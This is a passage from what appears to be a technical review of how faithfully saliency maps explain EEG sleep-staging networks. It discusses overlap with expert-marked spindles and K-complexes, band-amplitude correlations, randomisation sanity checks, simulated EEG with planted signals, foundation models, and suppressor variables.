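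Lee and colleagues drew plain gradient maps for two versions of one network, with and without the copied filters, to see what difference the filters made. They compared the maps with the output of DETOKS, a program that detects spindles and K-complexes. They acknowledge that DETOKS produces false positives but treat its output as correct for this comparison.

In the N2 epochs shown, both versions highlighted spindles, but only the one with the copied filters highlighted K-complexes. This fits Horie and colleagues' finding that a network trained in the ordinary way can ignore K-complexes. It also suggests that the architecture need not be the cause, because the two versions differed mainly in their starting filters. If the ordinary version does ignore K-complexes, this doesn't seem to reduce its accuracy much, since the copied filters raised the network's accuracy by only about one percentage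 point on a dataset of 153 recordings.

However, the evidence consists of example figures, with no overlap score. Lee and colleagues also highlighted only the regions around the ten highest values in each epoch. At 100 samples a second, ten samples cover a tenth of a second of a 30-second epoch. A K-complex could considerably affect the ordinary network without containing any of those ten samples.

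The same maps could also look noticeably better or worse against a different detector. *TRIER* uses DETOKS both to show that the copied filters contain spindles and K-complexes and to locate these waveforms in the recordings, so an error in how DETOKS defines a K-complex would affect both comparisons. *A Personalized Semi-Automatic Sleep Spindle Detection (PSASD) framework* describes a later spindle detector whose F1 score was 19% higher than that of DETOKS on one dataset and 4% higher on another.

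### Correlation with a frequency band

Sandhu and colleagues compared each map with the amplitude of a frequency band instead of marking individual waveforms. They chose one band for each stage: 12–15 Hz for N2, 0.5–4 Hz for N3, 8–13 Hz for Wake, 4–7 Hz for N1 and 2–6 Hz for REM. They filtered each epoch to leave only that band, traced its amplitude over the 30 seconds, and calculated the Spearman correlation between this trace and the map. This correlation compares ranks, so it is 1 when ranking all 3,000 samples by map value and by amplitude gives the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

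These are the average correlations on Sleep-EDF, a set of recordings from 20 healthy adults. The last column is the plain average of the other five:

| Method | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.092 | 0.118 | 0.204 | 0.290 | 0.199 | 0.181 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.139 | 0.104 |
| SHAP | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.084 | 0.095 |
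| Plain gradient | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.121 | 0.072 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Integrated gradients did best in every stage, but even its N2 correlation of 0.204 is weak. The map's ranks account for about 4% of the variation in the amplitude's ranks (0.204 squared). Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.025 is close to zero, although its coarse map puts it at a disadvantage in a sample-by-sample comparison.

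#### The stated ranking

Sandhu and colleagues rank the methods as integrated gradients, SHAP, DeepLIFT, plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and write that this order is consistent across all settings. Their Sleep-EDF results don't follow this order in any sleep stage. SHAP comes fourth in every stage except N3, where it comes second but the plain gradient falls below Grad-CAM. The averages over the five stages don't follow the order either, because DeepLIFT is slightly ahead of SHAP.

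The order does hold, on average, for their other dataset, DREAMT, in which they divided 100 people into four groups by sleep apnoea severity. But SHAP came second there because of its N3 correlations. For N2, DeepLIFT was ahead of SHAP in all four groups. Integrated gradients wasn't always first either, since SHAP had the higher N3 correlation in the group with mild apnoea (0.216 against 0.197). The N2 figures are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking for choosing a method to explain N2 decisions.

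#### The confidence intervals

In N2, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.135 to 0.270 for integrated gradients and −0.046 to 0.096 for Grad-CAM. The paper marks the Grad-CAM correlation as statistically significant even though its interval includes zero. The same is true of nine of the 23 results marked significant on Sleep-EDF.

An interval and a test that describe the same average normally agree, so if a 95% interval includes zero, the P value should be above 0.05, well above the paper's threshold of 0.002. Sandhu and colleagues say that with 3,000 samples per epoch, even a small effect can be significant when the interval includes zero. But they also state that both calculations use epochs, not samples, as the unit of analysis, so the number of samples in an epoch shouldn't affect either one.

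The intervals are also surprisingly wide. Sleep-EDF has 42,308 epochs, and an average over thousands of N2 epochs should be much more precise than ±0.07, which is roughly the precision of a single correlation calculated from 800 independent points. The intervals and the tests probably come from different calculations, and neither reliably indicates how well the results would hold for new sleepers. Epochs from one person resemble each other, so it would be better to calculate an average for each of the 20 sleepers and measure how much those averages vary.

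#### What the N2 correlation misses

The N2 reference largely excludes K-complexes, because its 12–15 Hz filter removes most of a slow wave lasting half a second or more. If a network relied on a K-complex and the map correctly highlighted it, the highlight would usually fall where the 12–15 Hz amplitude was unremarkable, which would lower the correlation. A faithful map could therefore score worse than one that misses the K-complexes.

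The correlation depends mostly on samples outside spindles, because they make up most of an N2 epoch. Suppose spindles make up the tenth of the epoch with the highest 12–15 Hz amplitude. A map that ranks every spindle sample above everything else, but puts the samples within each group in random order, has a correlation of 0.27, whereas a map that ranks the spindles below everything else, but follows the rises and falls of the background perfectly, reaches 0.46.

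These figures come from the Spearman formula, which for a large number of samples is 1 minus six times the average squared difference in rank, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1. The average squared difference is 0.122 for the map that ranks spindles highest and 0.090 for the map that ranks them lowest. The 0.204 for integrated gradients could come from a map that nearly always highlights spindles or from one that mostly follows the background.

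The paper also shows a map for an N2 epoch from the DREAMT group without sleep apnoea, with peaks near seconds 5 and 25 that coincide with bursts of spindle activity. The map's correlation is 0.270, compared with an average of 0.094 for N2 epochs in that group. Sandhu and colleagues say they chose the examples with the highest correlations, so this one is not typical.

### What amplitude alone would score

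Larger waves tend to get larger values from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP because these methods multiply gradients by the signal or by its difference from a baseline. Sandhu and colleagues compare these values with a reference that is itself an amplitude, which they acknowledge could account for some of the correlation. They plan to compare the methods with trivial maps that don't use the network.

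This could happen, in an extreme case, with a network whose class score is the total power of the epoch, c × Σ x(t)², where c is a constant. The gradient at each sample is 2c × x(t), and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives c × x(t)², which is the squared signal scaled by c. That map describes the network correctly, but the network responds to any large wave, whatever its frequency or shape. In N3, where delta waves dominate the signal, the map would still correlate well with delta amplitude.

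The N3 results look much like this. On Sleep-EDF, the three methods that multiply by the signal have correlations between 0.121 and 0.290, while the plain gradient, which doesn't, has 0.005. In the four DREAMT groups, the plain gradient's N3 correlation is negative, between −0.025 and −0.090, while integrated gradients ranges from 0.197 to 0.314. In N2, activity at 12–15 Hz makes up much less of the total amplitude, so multiplying by the signal should help less. The plain gradient's correlation there (0.131) is close to DeepLIFT's (0.138) and higher than SHAP's (0.091). The N2 correlations are therefore harder to explain by amplitude, even though some of them are smaller.

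A direct control is to score the raw signal's amplitude as if it were a saliency map. In the epoch with 3 seconds of spindles, the top tenth of the amplitude map is the 3 seconds with the largest waves. K-complexes are among the largest waves in N2, so they might well fill 0.9 seconds of this, the typical amount in the MASS recordings. If spindles filled the other 2.1 seconds, the overlap would be seven times chance, compared with five times for the saliency map. If slow background waves took half of those 2.1 seconds, the overlap would fall to 1.05 seconds, or 3.5 times chance. An analyst would have to calculate the amplitude score on the same epochs to know whether the saliency map does better than amplitude alone.

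Results from simple detectors suggest that amplitude alone is enough to find many K-complexes. In *Sleep spindle and K-complex detection using tunable Q-factor wavelet transform*, Lajnef, Chaibi and colleagues (2015) developed a detector that separates the signal into short waves and oscillations before applying thresholds. When they skipped the separation and relied on a voltage threshold to find K-complexes, the detector still found 77% of those an expert had marked, although 49% of its detections were false.

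In *Factors affecting discrepancies between scorers in manual sleep spindle detections*, Tamamoto, Fujie and colleagues (2024) used a rule that marks a spindle wherever the amplitude at 12–14 Hz exceeds a threshold. Its agreement with two experienced scorers ranged from a kappa of 0.34 to 0.53, depending on the scorer and the threshold, while the scorers' agreement with each other was 0.41. A saliency map that locates spindles about as well as a person might therefore do no more than a filter and a threshold.

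Amplitude can even be part of the experts' definition. According to *Meet Spinky* (Lajnef, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2017), the MASS K-complex marks include only waves of at least 75 microvolts from peak to peak. A map that favours large waves will therefore tend to overlap with those marks, whatever features the network uses.

Sleep-CAM is less open to this objection. It rescales its features relative to one another at each moment before computing the map, so a wave shouldn't automatically get a higher value just because it is larger. The K-complex result is the best evidence that the map reflects more than amplitude, since a map that followed amplitude would have ranked K-complexes near the top in N2. The same result counts against the idea that Sleep-CAM imitates a human scorer.

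### How far experts agree on the waveforms

Every overlap score depends on marks that another expert might have placed differently. In *From sleep staging to spindle detection*, Grieger, Mehrkanoon and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between pairs of experts in MODA and tested a spindle detector, SUMOv2, on the same recordings. The table lists their F1 scores with kappas from other studies:

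| Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lajnef and colleagues (2015) | Two experts, spindles | Kappa 0.64 |
| Lajnef and colleagues (2015) | Two experts, K-complexes | Kappa 0.51 |
| *Meet Spinky* | Two MASS experts, spindles | Kappa about 0.4 |
| Tamamoto and colleagues | Two scorers, spindles | Kappa 0.41 |
| Grieger and colleagues | Pairs of experts, spindles | F1 0.59 |
| Grieger and colleagues | SUMOv2 and individual experts | F1 0.72 |
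| Grieger and colleagues | SUMOv2 and the experts' consensus | F1 0.83 |

Even with these figures, experts may disagree about where a spindle starts and ends. Grieger and colleagues count two marks as the same spindle if their overlap is at least 20% of the total time the two marks cover. Two one-second marks that share only 0.4 seconds pass this test, because together they cover 1.6 seconds. A saliency map that matched one of those marks perfectly would have most of its highlight outside the other.

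Much of the disagreement between scorers seems to come from how large a burst has to be before they call it a spindle. Of Tamamoto and colleagues' two scorers, A marked an average of 538 spindles a night and B marked 1,276. The amplitude rule matched A best with a threshold of 11 microvolts and B best with one of 8. B's marks covered 80% of the time A had marked, but A's covered only 31% of the time B had marked. If a map highlighted exactly the spindles B marked, an analyst who used A's marks would conclude that more than two-thirds of the highlighted time was misplaced.

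Experts also miss spindles that they would accept if someone pointed them out. Lajnef and colleagues (2015) showed an expert the events that their detector had found but the expert hadn't marked. The expert accepted many of them, and the share of false spindle detections fell from 39% to 21% after a rerun with the corrected marks. Some of this drop could be because seeing the detector's answer influenced the expert. *Automatic sleep spindle detection* also suggests that many apparent false alarms are spindles the experts missed, and finds that a detector's results depend more on the choice of expert than on the choice of detector. It cites a study in which experts who scored the same recordings twice agreed with themselves at an F1 score of 72%, compared with 61% between experts.

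Errors in the expert's marks that are unrelated to the map usually lower the measured overlap, so a modest score may underestimate how well the map locates spindles. But errors can also raise the overlap. If an expert marks only large spindles and the map gives large waves high values, the two will agree more closely than if the expert had marked every spindle.

Consensus marks reduce the effect of individual scorers' habits. *Massive online data annotation, crowdsourcing to generate high quality sleep spindle annotations*, which introduced MODA, describes an earlier project in which individual experts averaged an F1 score of 0.67 against the experts' consensus. The combined judgement of people with no expertise reached the same score. Researchers could compare a saliency map's overlap with the MODA consensus to a single expert's overlap on the same recordings. The expert's overlap would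 be a realistic upper limit on what to expect from the map.

The MASS K-complex marks come from only one expert, as do the marks that Horie and colleagues used. Mistaken marks on ordinary background could have diluted the pattern and hidden a real tendency for Sleep-CAM to highlight K-complexes. This is less likely because the same expert's spindle marks produced a clear pattern, but experts seem to agree less about K-complexes than about spindles. A second set of K-complex marks on the three recordings would help rule out this explanation.

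Existing marks also leave out much of the night. MODA covers short, clean stretches of N2 from a single electrode. *Expert Spindles in the Wild* (2026) presents about 150 hours of continuous EEG with roughly 30,000 marked spindles. With marks from N3 as well as N2, researchers could check whether a network's N2 and N3 maps both highlight the spindles in N3 epochs. If both maps highlight them equally, spindles are probably not what separates N2 from N3 for that network.

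Many N2 epochs contain no marked waveform. Of 420 N2 epochs, one of Lajnef and colleagues' experts found no spindle in 176 and no K-complex in 221. An overlap score leaves these epochs out, although the network still has to classify them. They can help test whether a map highlights spindles or only strong 12–15 Hz activity. An analyst could find unmarked stretches with as much of this activity as a typical marked spindle, then compare the map's values there with its values on marked spindles. If the values are equally high, the map is probably responding to amplitude in that band. Two experts should check the unmarked stretches first, because some may be spindles that the original expert missed.

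## Tests with known answers: simulated EEG, scrambled networks and different architectures

Overlap with an expert's marks can show that a map highlights spindles, but the network might not use them. Some researchers therefore use tests where they know part of the answer beforehand. They scramble what the network has learned, so that a faithful map has to change, or they plant a signal in artificial EEG, so that they know which stretch determines the label.

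### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a randomisation test that analysts can use without knowing what the network relies on. An analyst computes a map, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same input. Scrambling the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that looks the same afterwards can't have depended on that learning. The analyst can also scramble one layer after another, starting from the output, to see how quickly the map changes.

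In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of their training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of them, which it could do only by memorising individual images. On new images it did no better than guessing. The equivalent for sleep would be a network trained on epochs with shuffled stage labels. If its N2 map still peaked on the spindle, a similar peak from a network trained on the correct labels would be no evidence that it had learned to link spindles with N2.

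In tests on photographs and on small images of digits and clothes, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed when the network was scrambled. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

When the researchers kept the signs in maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The maps stayed similar if they removed the signs, and in one example a bird was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. The unsigned maps stay similar because both methods multiply the gradient by the input. Suppose scrambling leaves an EEG network with random gradients of about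 the same size at every sample. If a K-complex reaches 100 microvolts and the background 10, the product will still be about ten times larger at the K-complex, even though the network no longer distinguishes K-complexes from other activity.

Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on how similarity was measured. When measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, its maps for the photograph network changed about as little after scrambling as those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test.

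The scrambling test is easy to pass. Even a method that converted the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because scrambling the weights would completely change its map.

### The task affects the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing the test can be misleading too. Each image in the digit dataset contains only a digit. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a good map for a random network might do the same, because no other part of the image produces much response. The two maps would then look alike even if the method described both networks correctly.

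To check this, they designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should respond to different things. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any. Each reached 99% accuracy. In another, they paired two photographs and labeled each pair according to only one of them. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that mattered. Both also gave visibly different maps for a random network, although Guided Backpropagation had failed this test on ordinary images.

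Their evidence is a set of example maps, which is weaker than a similarity score over a whole dataset. But one clear case is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model. They object that, with suitable tasks, the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good methods from bad.

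Many N2 epochs probably resemble the digit images in this respect. A large K-complex on a quiet background will strongly activate almost any set of filters, trained or random. If a map highlights the K-complex both before and after scrambling, the method may be at fault, or both networks may respond mainly to the K-complex. An epoch with several prominent waveforms, only some of which are relevant to the sleep stage, would be a better test.

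### Scrambling networks for other time series

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, adapted the test to time series. They scrambled each network layer by layer, starting from the output, measured the structural similarity between the original map and each new one, and averaged over layers and samples. The resulting average was one of six scores they calculated for nine methods. For classification, they used two kinds of convolutional network and six public datasets, none of them EEG.

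Maps from the plain gradient and integrated gradients consistently changed when the weights changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) often didn't. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the input. Grad-CAM was in neither group.

No method did best on all six scores, and the scores were nearly uncorrelated. Integrated gradients, for example, produced different maps when the researchers scrambled the network, but similar maps for the most and least likely classes. In sleep staging, that would mean similar maps for N2 and Wake on the same epoch. Grad-CAM's maps differed most between classes.

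The scores depended much more on the dataset than on the choice of network. A method's good result on engine noise or hand movements is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on sleep EEG.

### Planted signals in simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, combined scrambling with a test of whether the map points to the right place. They generated one-second windows of 62-channel EEG with software that models how activity inside the brain spreads to the scalp. Each window contained a planted signal, and the network had to classify it in one of three tasks:

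- **Timing (four classes):** a brief wave near 60, 500 or 900 milliseconds. The fourth class had the same wave at 500 milliseconds but from a different part of the brain.
- **Frequency (four classes):** a burst lasting 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, at 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 Hz.
- **Location (two classes):** a signal from the left or the right half of the brain.

They trained a separate convolutional network for each task and repeated everything at five noise levels. The second column below converts their decibel figures into a ratio of noise power to signal power:

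| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise power ÷ signal power | Timing accuracy | Frequency accuracy | Location accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 2 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 dB | 16 | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 dB | 40 | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| −19 dB | 79 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| −23 dB | 200 | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| Guessing | – | 25% | 25% | 50% |

To test timing and frequency, they scored each map by the share of its total relevance that fell on the planted signal. To test location, they compared the map's distribution over the scalp with the true one. They then scrambled the model's weights and, separately, the labels, and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals.

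These are the results for the methods that matter most here. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that also uses higher derivatives:

| Method | Finds the signal in time | Finds it on the scalp | Changes after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Well | Yes |
| LRP and gradient × input | Nearly as well | Well | Yes |
| Plain gradient | Well | Well | Very little |
| Grad-CAM | Poorly | Best, unless noise is high | Yes |
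| Grad-CAM++ | Worst, or close to it | Well | Very little |

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP for general use and advise caution with the plain gradient. The plain gradient was the most common method in the 33 EEG papers they reviewed, so their advice affects a lot of published work. Integrated gradients was not among the twelve methods, although the key to one figure mislabels gradient × input as integrated gradients.

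#### Why DeepLIFT did well

They suggest that DeepLIFT did best because it handles saturation, where strong evidence leaves the gradient at zero. But gradient × input did nearly as well without handling saturation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the two methods give the same map when the network's only nonlinearities are cut-offs at zero, it has no added constants, and the baseline is zero. This network used such cut-offs and the baseline was zero, so similar results are unsurprising. Much of the advantage over the plain gradient may come from multiplying by the signal. The amplitude control described earlier would have tested this.

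The frequency scores are also less impressive because the burst fills about half of the window, so a map that spread its relevance evenly would put about half of it on the burst. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal call a method sensitive if its average score exceeds 0.55, barely above that level. In the timing task, the planted wave lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds, so an even map would score only 0.05 to 0.10. The timing results are therefore much stronger evidence that a method can find a signal.

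#### Why Grad-CAM did badly

Grad-CAM's poor timing follows almost directly from the network's design. The network has five convolutional layers along time, with filters five samples long, and a pooling step after each of the first four. Each position in the last layer's output depends on 140 samples, or 0.56 seconds, and neighbouring positions are 0.064 seconds apart. This makes the map too coarse to isolate a wave lasting 0.05 seconds.

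The problem should be smaller in sleep staging. In SleepXAI, each Grad-CAM position covers 1.3 seconds, about 4% of a 30-second epoch, whereas in this test each position covers more than half of the window. Grad-CAM could therefore fail the test and still show roughly where a spindle lies in an epoch.

#### Why the plain gradient failed

The plain gradient passed the scrambling test in two studies and failed it in this one. It may have failed because even random filters respond to the shape of the input. Adebayo and colleagues show that in a simple convolutional network, the gradient at each point depends on which nearby filter outputs are above zero. This pattern changes at an edge, so an edge can show up in the map even when the weights are random. The start of a planted wave could show up in the same way.

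The failure on labels is harder to interpret because Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal don't say whether they retrained the network on shuffled labels or asked the trained network for the map of a different class. In the second case, similar maps could be correct, because evidence for a burst at 8–13 Hz and evidence against one at 14–30 Hz come from the same half second of signal. With only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients differ only in sign, and a map of absolute values is identical for both.

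#### What a planted signal establishes

The experimenters know where they put the information, but the network may use only part of it. In the timing task, it could recognise three of the classes by their waves and assign everything else to the fourth. A faithful map for the fourth class might then highlight the places where the other waves were missing, and the score would count this as an error. The same problem arises with N1 in real sleep, because scorers recognise it partly by what is absent. A network that is right 42% of the time also often misses the planted burst, so a map that doesn't highlight the burst may be faithful.

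The study also tested only one network design, on one-second windows, and none of the planted signals was a spindle or a K-complex. The 8–13 Hz and 14–30 Hz bursts come closest to spindles, but each band covers only part of the 11–16 Hz spindle range and extends well beyond it. The windows contained no conspicuous events unrelated to the label, such as a large artefact or a slow wave.

A test for sleep EEG could adapt Yona and Greenfeld's idea of using two tasks on the same images. Every 30-second epoch would contain an artificial spindle and an artificial K-complex, placed at random times on real background EEG free of both. One network would learn to distinguish 12 Hz spindles from 14 Hz ones, and another would learn from the same epochs to distinguish normal K-complexes from upside-down ones. Neither could reach high accuracy without using the waveform it was trained to classify. A faithful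 map should therefore highlight the spindle for the first network and the K-complex for the second, while a map that only follows amplitude would highlight the K-complex for both.

### Artificial spindles

Mofrad, Gilmore and colleagues (2022), in *Waveform detection by deep learning reveals multi-area spindles*, tested a network on artificial spindles. They wanted to know how widely spindles spread across the brain, so their networks detected spindles in half-second windows instead of staging sleep. They trained a separate network for each person or animal and took the training labels from an algorithm that compares power at 9–18 Hz with power at other frequencies.

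To see how a network trained on scalp EEG works, they gave it six artificial signals, each half a second long. All contained white noise, which has equal power at every frequency:

1. A spindle
2. A spindle in only half of the window
3. Two spindles of different sizes
4. A theta wave
5. Nothing else
6. Brownian noise, which is strongest at low frequencies

They then looked at the output of the last convolutional layer and at a plain gradient map. In the layer's output, an example feature map peaked once in each cycle of the oscillation, and most other filters gave a similar pattern. For the half-spindle signal, the gradient map marked only the half of the window with the spindle as important. For the signal with two spindles, it marked the larger one as more important.

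The half-spindle result is encouraging, but a map of amplitude would look the same. Theta is a better control because a theta wave as large as a spindle should not count as evidence for a spindle. Mofrad and colleagues don't discuss what the gradient map showed for theta. They describe their results without scores and use the plain gradient, whose maps hardly changed when the network was scrambled in the simulated-EEG study. Repeating the six maps with random weights would show whether the highlighted half depends on what the network learned.

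This network's labels come from a formula, so we also know more about its task than about a sleep stager's. Activity at other frequencies lowers the power ratio wherever in the window it occurs. A network that had learned the formula well would therefore respond to the noise beside the half-spindle too, and a map that left this part blank would be slightly wrong. Mofrad and colleagues could have checked whether their network responds to this noise by varying it and recording the output.

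### Equal accuracy, different maps

Researchers can also compare two networks trained on the same recordings. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues compared EEGNet, a small network designed for EEG, with ResNet18, a deeper one designed for photographs. EEGNet was right 52% of the time and ResNet18 53% when classifying which of three pictures a person was looking at (chance is 33%). EEGNet was right 69% of the time and ResNet18 63% when classifying whether a stretch of EEG came before or after a sound (chance is 50%).

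The maps for the picture task all had their highest values in the first 0.3 seconds, but they highlighted different locations. EEGNet's maps highlighted electrodes at the back of the head, where responses to pictures are strongest. Even for ResNet18 alone, the apparent location depended on the method, with the Grad-CAM map highlighting both the back and front of the head and the plain gradient map favouring the centre.

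Each network could be using the electrodes its own maps highlight, because activity from one part of the brain reaches many electrodes and a network can get similar information from different ones. The maps may also differ because the two architectures process electrodes differently. Similar accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, or even that the networks give the same answers. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on only about 28% of trials (0.52 × 0.53). Two sleep-staging networks with the same accuracy could likewise differ in how much they use spindles.

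The right answer for the sound task is partly known, since the EEG before a sound can't contain a response to it. The plain gradient maps for these stretches looked much like the maps for stretches after the sound, while Grad-CAM's maps were faint and diffuse, as one might expect when there is no response to find. The plain gradient maps could also be right, because they show something different, namely where a small change would affect the score. A wave about 0.1 seconds into the window would be strong evidence that a sound had occurred, so the network should be sensitive at that point even when there is no wave.

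#### Resemblance to the signal

On the resemblance score described earlier, Grad-CAM scored 0.72 in EEGNet's first layer and zero in the later ones, while the plain gradient scored 0.39. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues calculated a correlation at each moment and used the highest value for each person, so these figures reflect each person's best moment rather than the whole response.

A saliency map can closely resemble the EEG without explaining anything about the network. A map that copied the absolute value of the EEG would score 1 for every network, including a scrambled one. In an N2 epoch, a map that follows every K-complex would resemble the signal closely even if the network used only the spindles. A faithful map can also score low if the network relies on a small wave and ignores a large one.

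The zeros for EEGNet's later layers probably come from merging the electrodes, so they don't mean that those layers discard the important features. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues warn that a network with a low score may have learned something useful that doesn't look like the average response.

### Why Grad-CAM's ranking varies

Grad-CAM comes near the top in some comparisons and near the bottom in others, mostly because the studies score different properties:

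| Study | What the score measures | Grad-CAM's result |
|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Change after scrambling | Passes, though not on every similarity measure |
| Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal | Change after scrambling | Among the best |
| Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal | Relevance on a planted signal in time | Among the worst |
| Löffler and colleagues | Difference between the maps for two classes | Best |
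| Löffler and colleagues | Effect of removing single highlighted samples | Above average |
| Löffler and colleagues | Effect of removing a continuous highlighted stretch | Fairly low |
| Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues | Resemblance to the EEG | Best in the first layer, zero in EEGNet's later layers |
| Sandhu and colleagues | Correlation with the amplitude of a frequency band | Worst on average |

These results are compatible. Grad-CAM's map changes when the trained weights or the class change, but it is coarse, so it does badly whenever the score requires precise timing. Only the two removal tests in the table measure whether the highlighted signal affects the output, and their results conflict.

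A coarse map may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which second of an epoch contains the evidence for N2. The planted-signal result suggests that such a map may not show whether a K-complex or the spindle right after it mattered. In either case, average rank is a poor basis for choosing a method, because a high score for resemblance doesn't make up for failing to reflect the network.

### Transformers and foundation models

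The simulated-EEG study tested only a convolutional network, and *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) notes the same limitation in earlier simulations generally. Many newer systems are foundation models, which are trained first on large amounts of unlabelled EEG and then on a specific task. Most are transformers, which divide the recording into short patches and combine information from all of them when processing each one. A value computed at one patch may therefore reflect signal from elsewhere in the recording.

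Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, compared six methods on five foundation models, using recordings of depression, general EEG abnormalities and brief clinical events. They had no sleep data. To score a method, they masked one channel at a time, measured how far the model's output fell, and correlated these drops with the importance the method gave each channel. These are some of their results for two models that distinguish people with depression from healthy people:

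| Method | CBraMod, healthy | CBraMod, depressed | EEGMamba, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.981 | 0.972 | 0.532 |
| SHAP | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.802 |
| Occlusion | 0.947 | 0.877 | 0.911 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.339 | 0.702 | −0.332 |

CBraMod is a transformer, while EEGMamba uses a different mechanism to process the patches in sequence. Integrated gradients did best for CBraMod and much worse for EEGMamba, so a method that works on one foundation model may not work on another. Occlusion scores high partly because it measures importance by masking parts of the input, as the test does.

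Ma and Wang attribute Grad-CAM's failure to the patches, which don't correspond to positions on the scalp as directly as convolutional feature maps do. This is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why Grad-CAM reached 0.702 for depressed people on the same model. The scores also describe averages over 100 samples and 19 channels, so they don't measure whether a method finds the right second in a single recording. In a sleep model with one-second patches, a map with one value per patch couldn't separate a spindle from a K-complex in the same patch.

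In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) trained six foundation models and EEGNet on ten datasets. They used the two sleep datasets only to measure accuracy and drew saliency maps for five of the others. One foundation model failed on almost every task. Average accuracy for the other six models, with each class counted equally, ranged only from 0.647 to 0.707. EEGNet scored lowest of the six, but it has 3,400 parameters, compared with 69 million in the largest model.

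The models' maps differed more than their accuracies. For imagined movements, all the maps highlighted the expected central electrodes, but those for EEGNet and two foundation models also highlighted the front of the head, so these models could have been responding to eye movements. BrainOmni's maps were the most diffuse. This may be partly due to the method, because Širca and colleagues used a version of LRP for most models but had to switch to gradient × input for BrainOmni and NeuroRVQ, where LRP was numerically unstable. But NeuroRVQ's maps were sharply focused, so the switch can't be the whole explanation.

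Širca and colleagues call a match with known physiology necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can be trusted. A match may not even be necessary if a model can learn a useful pattern that physiologists don't yet know. Širca and colleagues also left out two movement datasets in which removing the supposedly irrelevant electrodes reduced most models' performance more than removing the relevant ones, probably because of eye movements. These datasets would have been a good test of the maps, because a faithful map of those models should highlight the supposedly irrelevant electrodes.

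## What theory says can be inferred from a saliency map

The tests in the previous section apply to particular networks and recordings. A mathematical argument can cover a whole class of networks, but only if its assumptions hold for them, and nobody chose these assumptions with sleep staging in mind. Even a map that correctly shows which signals a network uses can mislead a reader who wants to know which signals carry information about sleep.

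### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a classifier with two channels. Channel 1 contains the signal of interest, s, plus a distractor, d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 contains only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose channel 1 records x₁ = s + d and channel 2 records x₂ = d, where s depends on the sleep stage and d is noise. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s. If s is 1 in N2 and −1 in other stages, and d is 5 at some moment, the channels read 6 and 5 in N2, and 4 and 5 otherwise. Channel 1 alone is a poor guide to the stage because d changes all the time, but the difference is always 1 or −1. The derivative of the score is 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, so a plain gradient map marks both equally. For the N2 reading, integrated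 gradients with a baseline of zero gives them 6 and −5. Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the class but is needed to cancel noise in another input.

A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and channel 2 has almost none (0.04), yet the best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight. Their figures imply that accuracy rises from about 93% with channel 1 alone to 99% with both. The weight is large because channel 2 has only a faint copy of the noise, which the classifier has to amplify to cancel the noise in channel 1.

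Noise from a reference electrode is a comparable case in sleep EEG. If several channels share an electrode behind the ear, muscle activity there enters all of them. Suppose that at one moment a spindle adds 15 microvolts to the central channel and muscle noise adds 30, while the channel at the back of the head has only the noise. A network can recover the spindle by subtracting the back channel from the central one. Integrated gradients would then assign 45 to the central channel and −30 to the back channel. A reader who saw only absolute values might conclude that the network had found a spindle at the back of the head.

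#### Whether the map is wrong

Changing the back channel alone would change the score, so the network uses that channel, and a map that highlights it is faithful. But it would be wrong to infer from the map that the channel carries information about the sleep stage.

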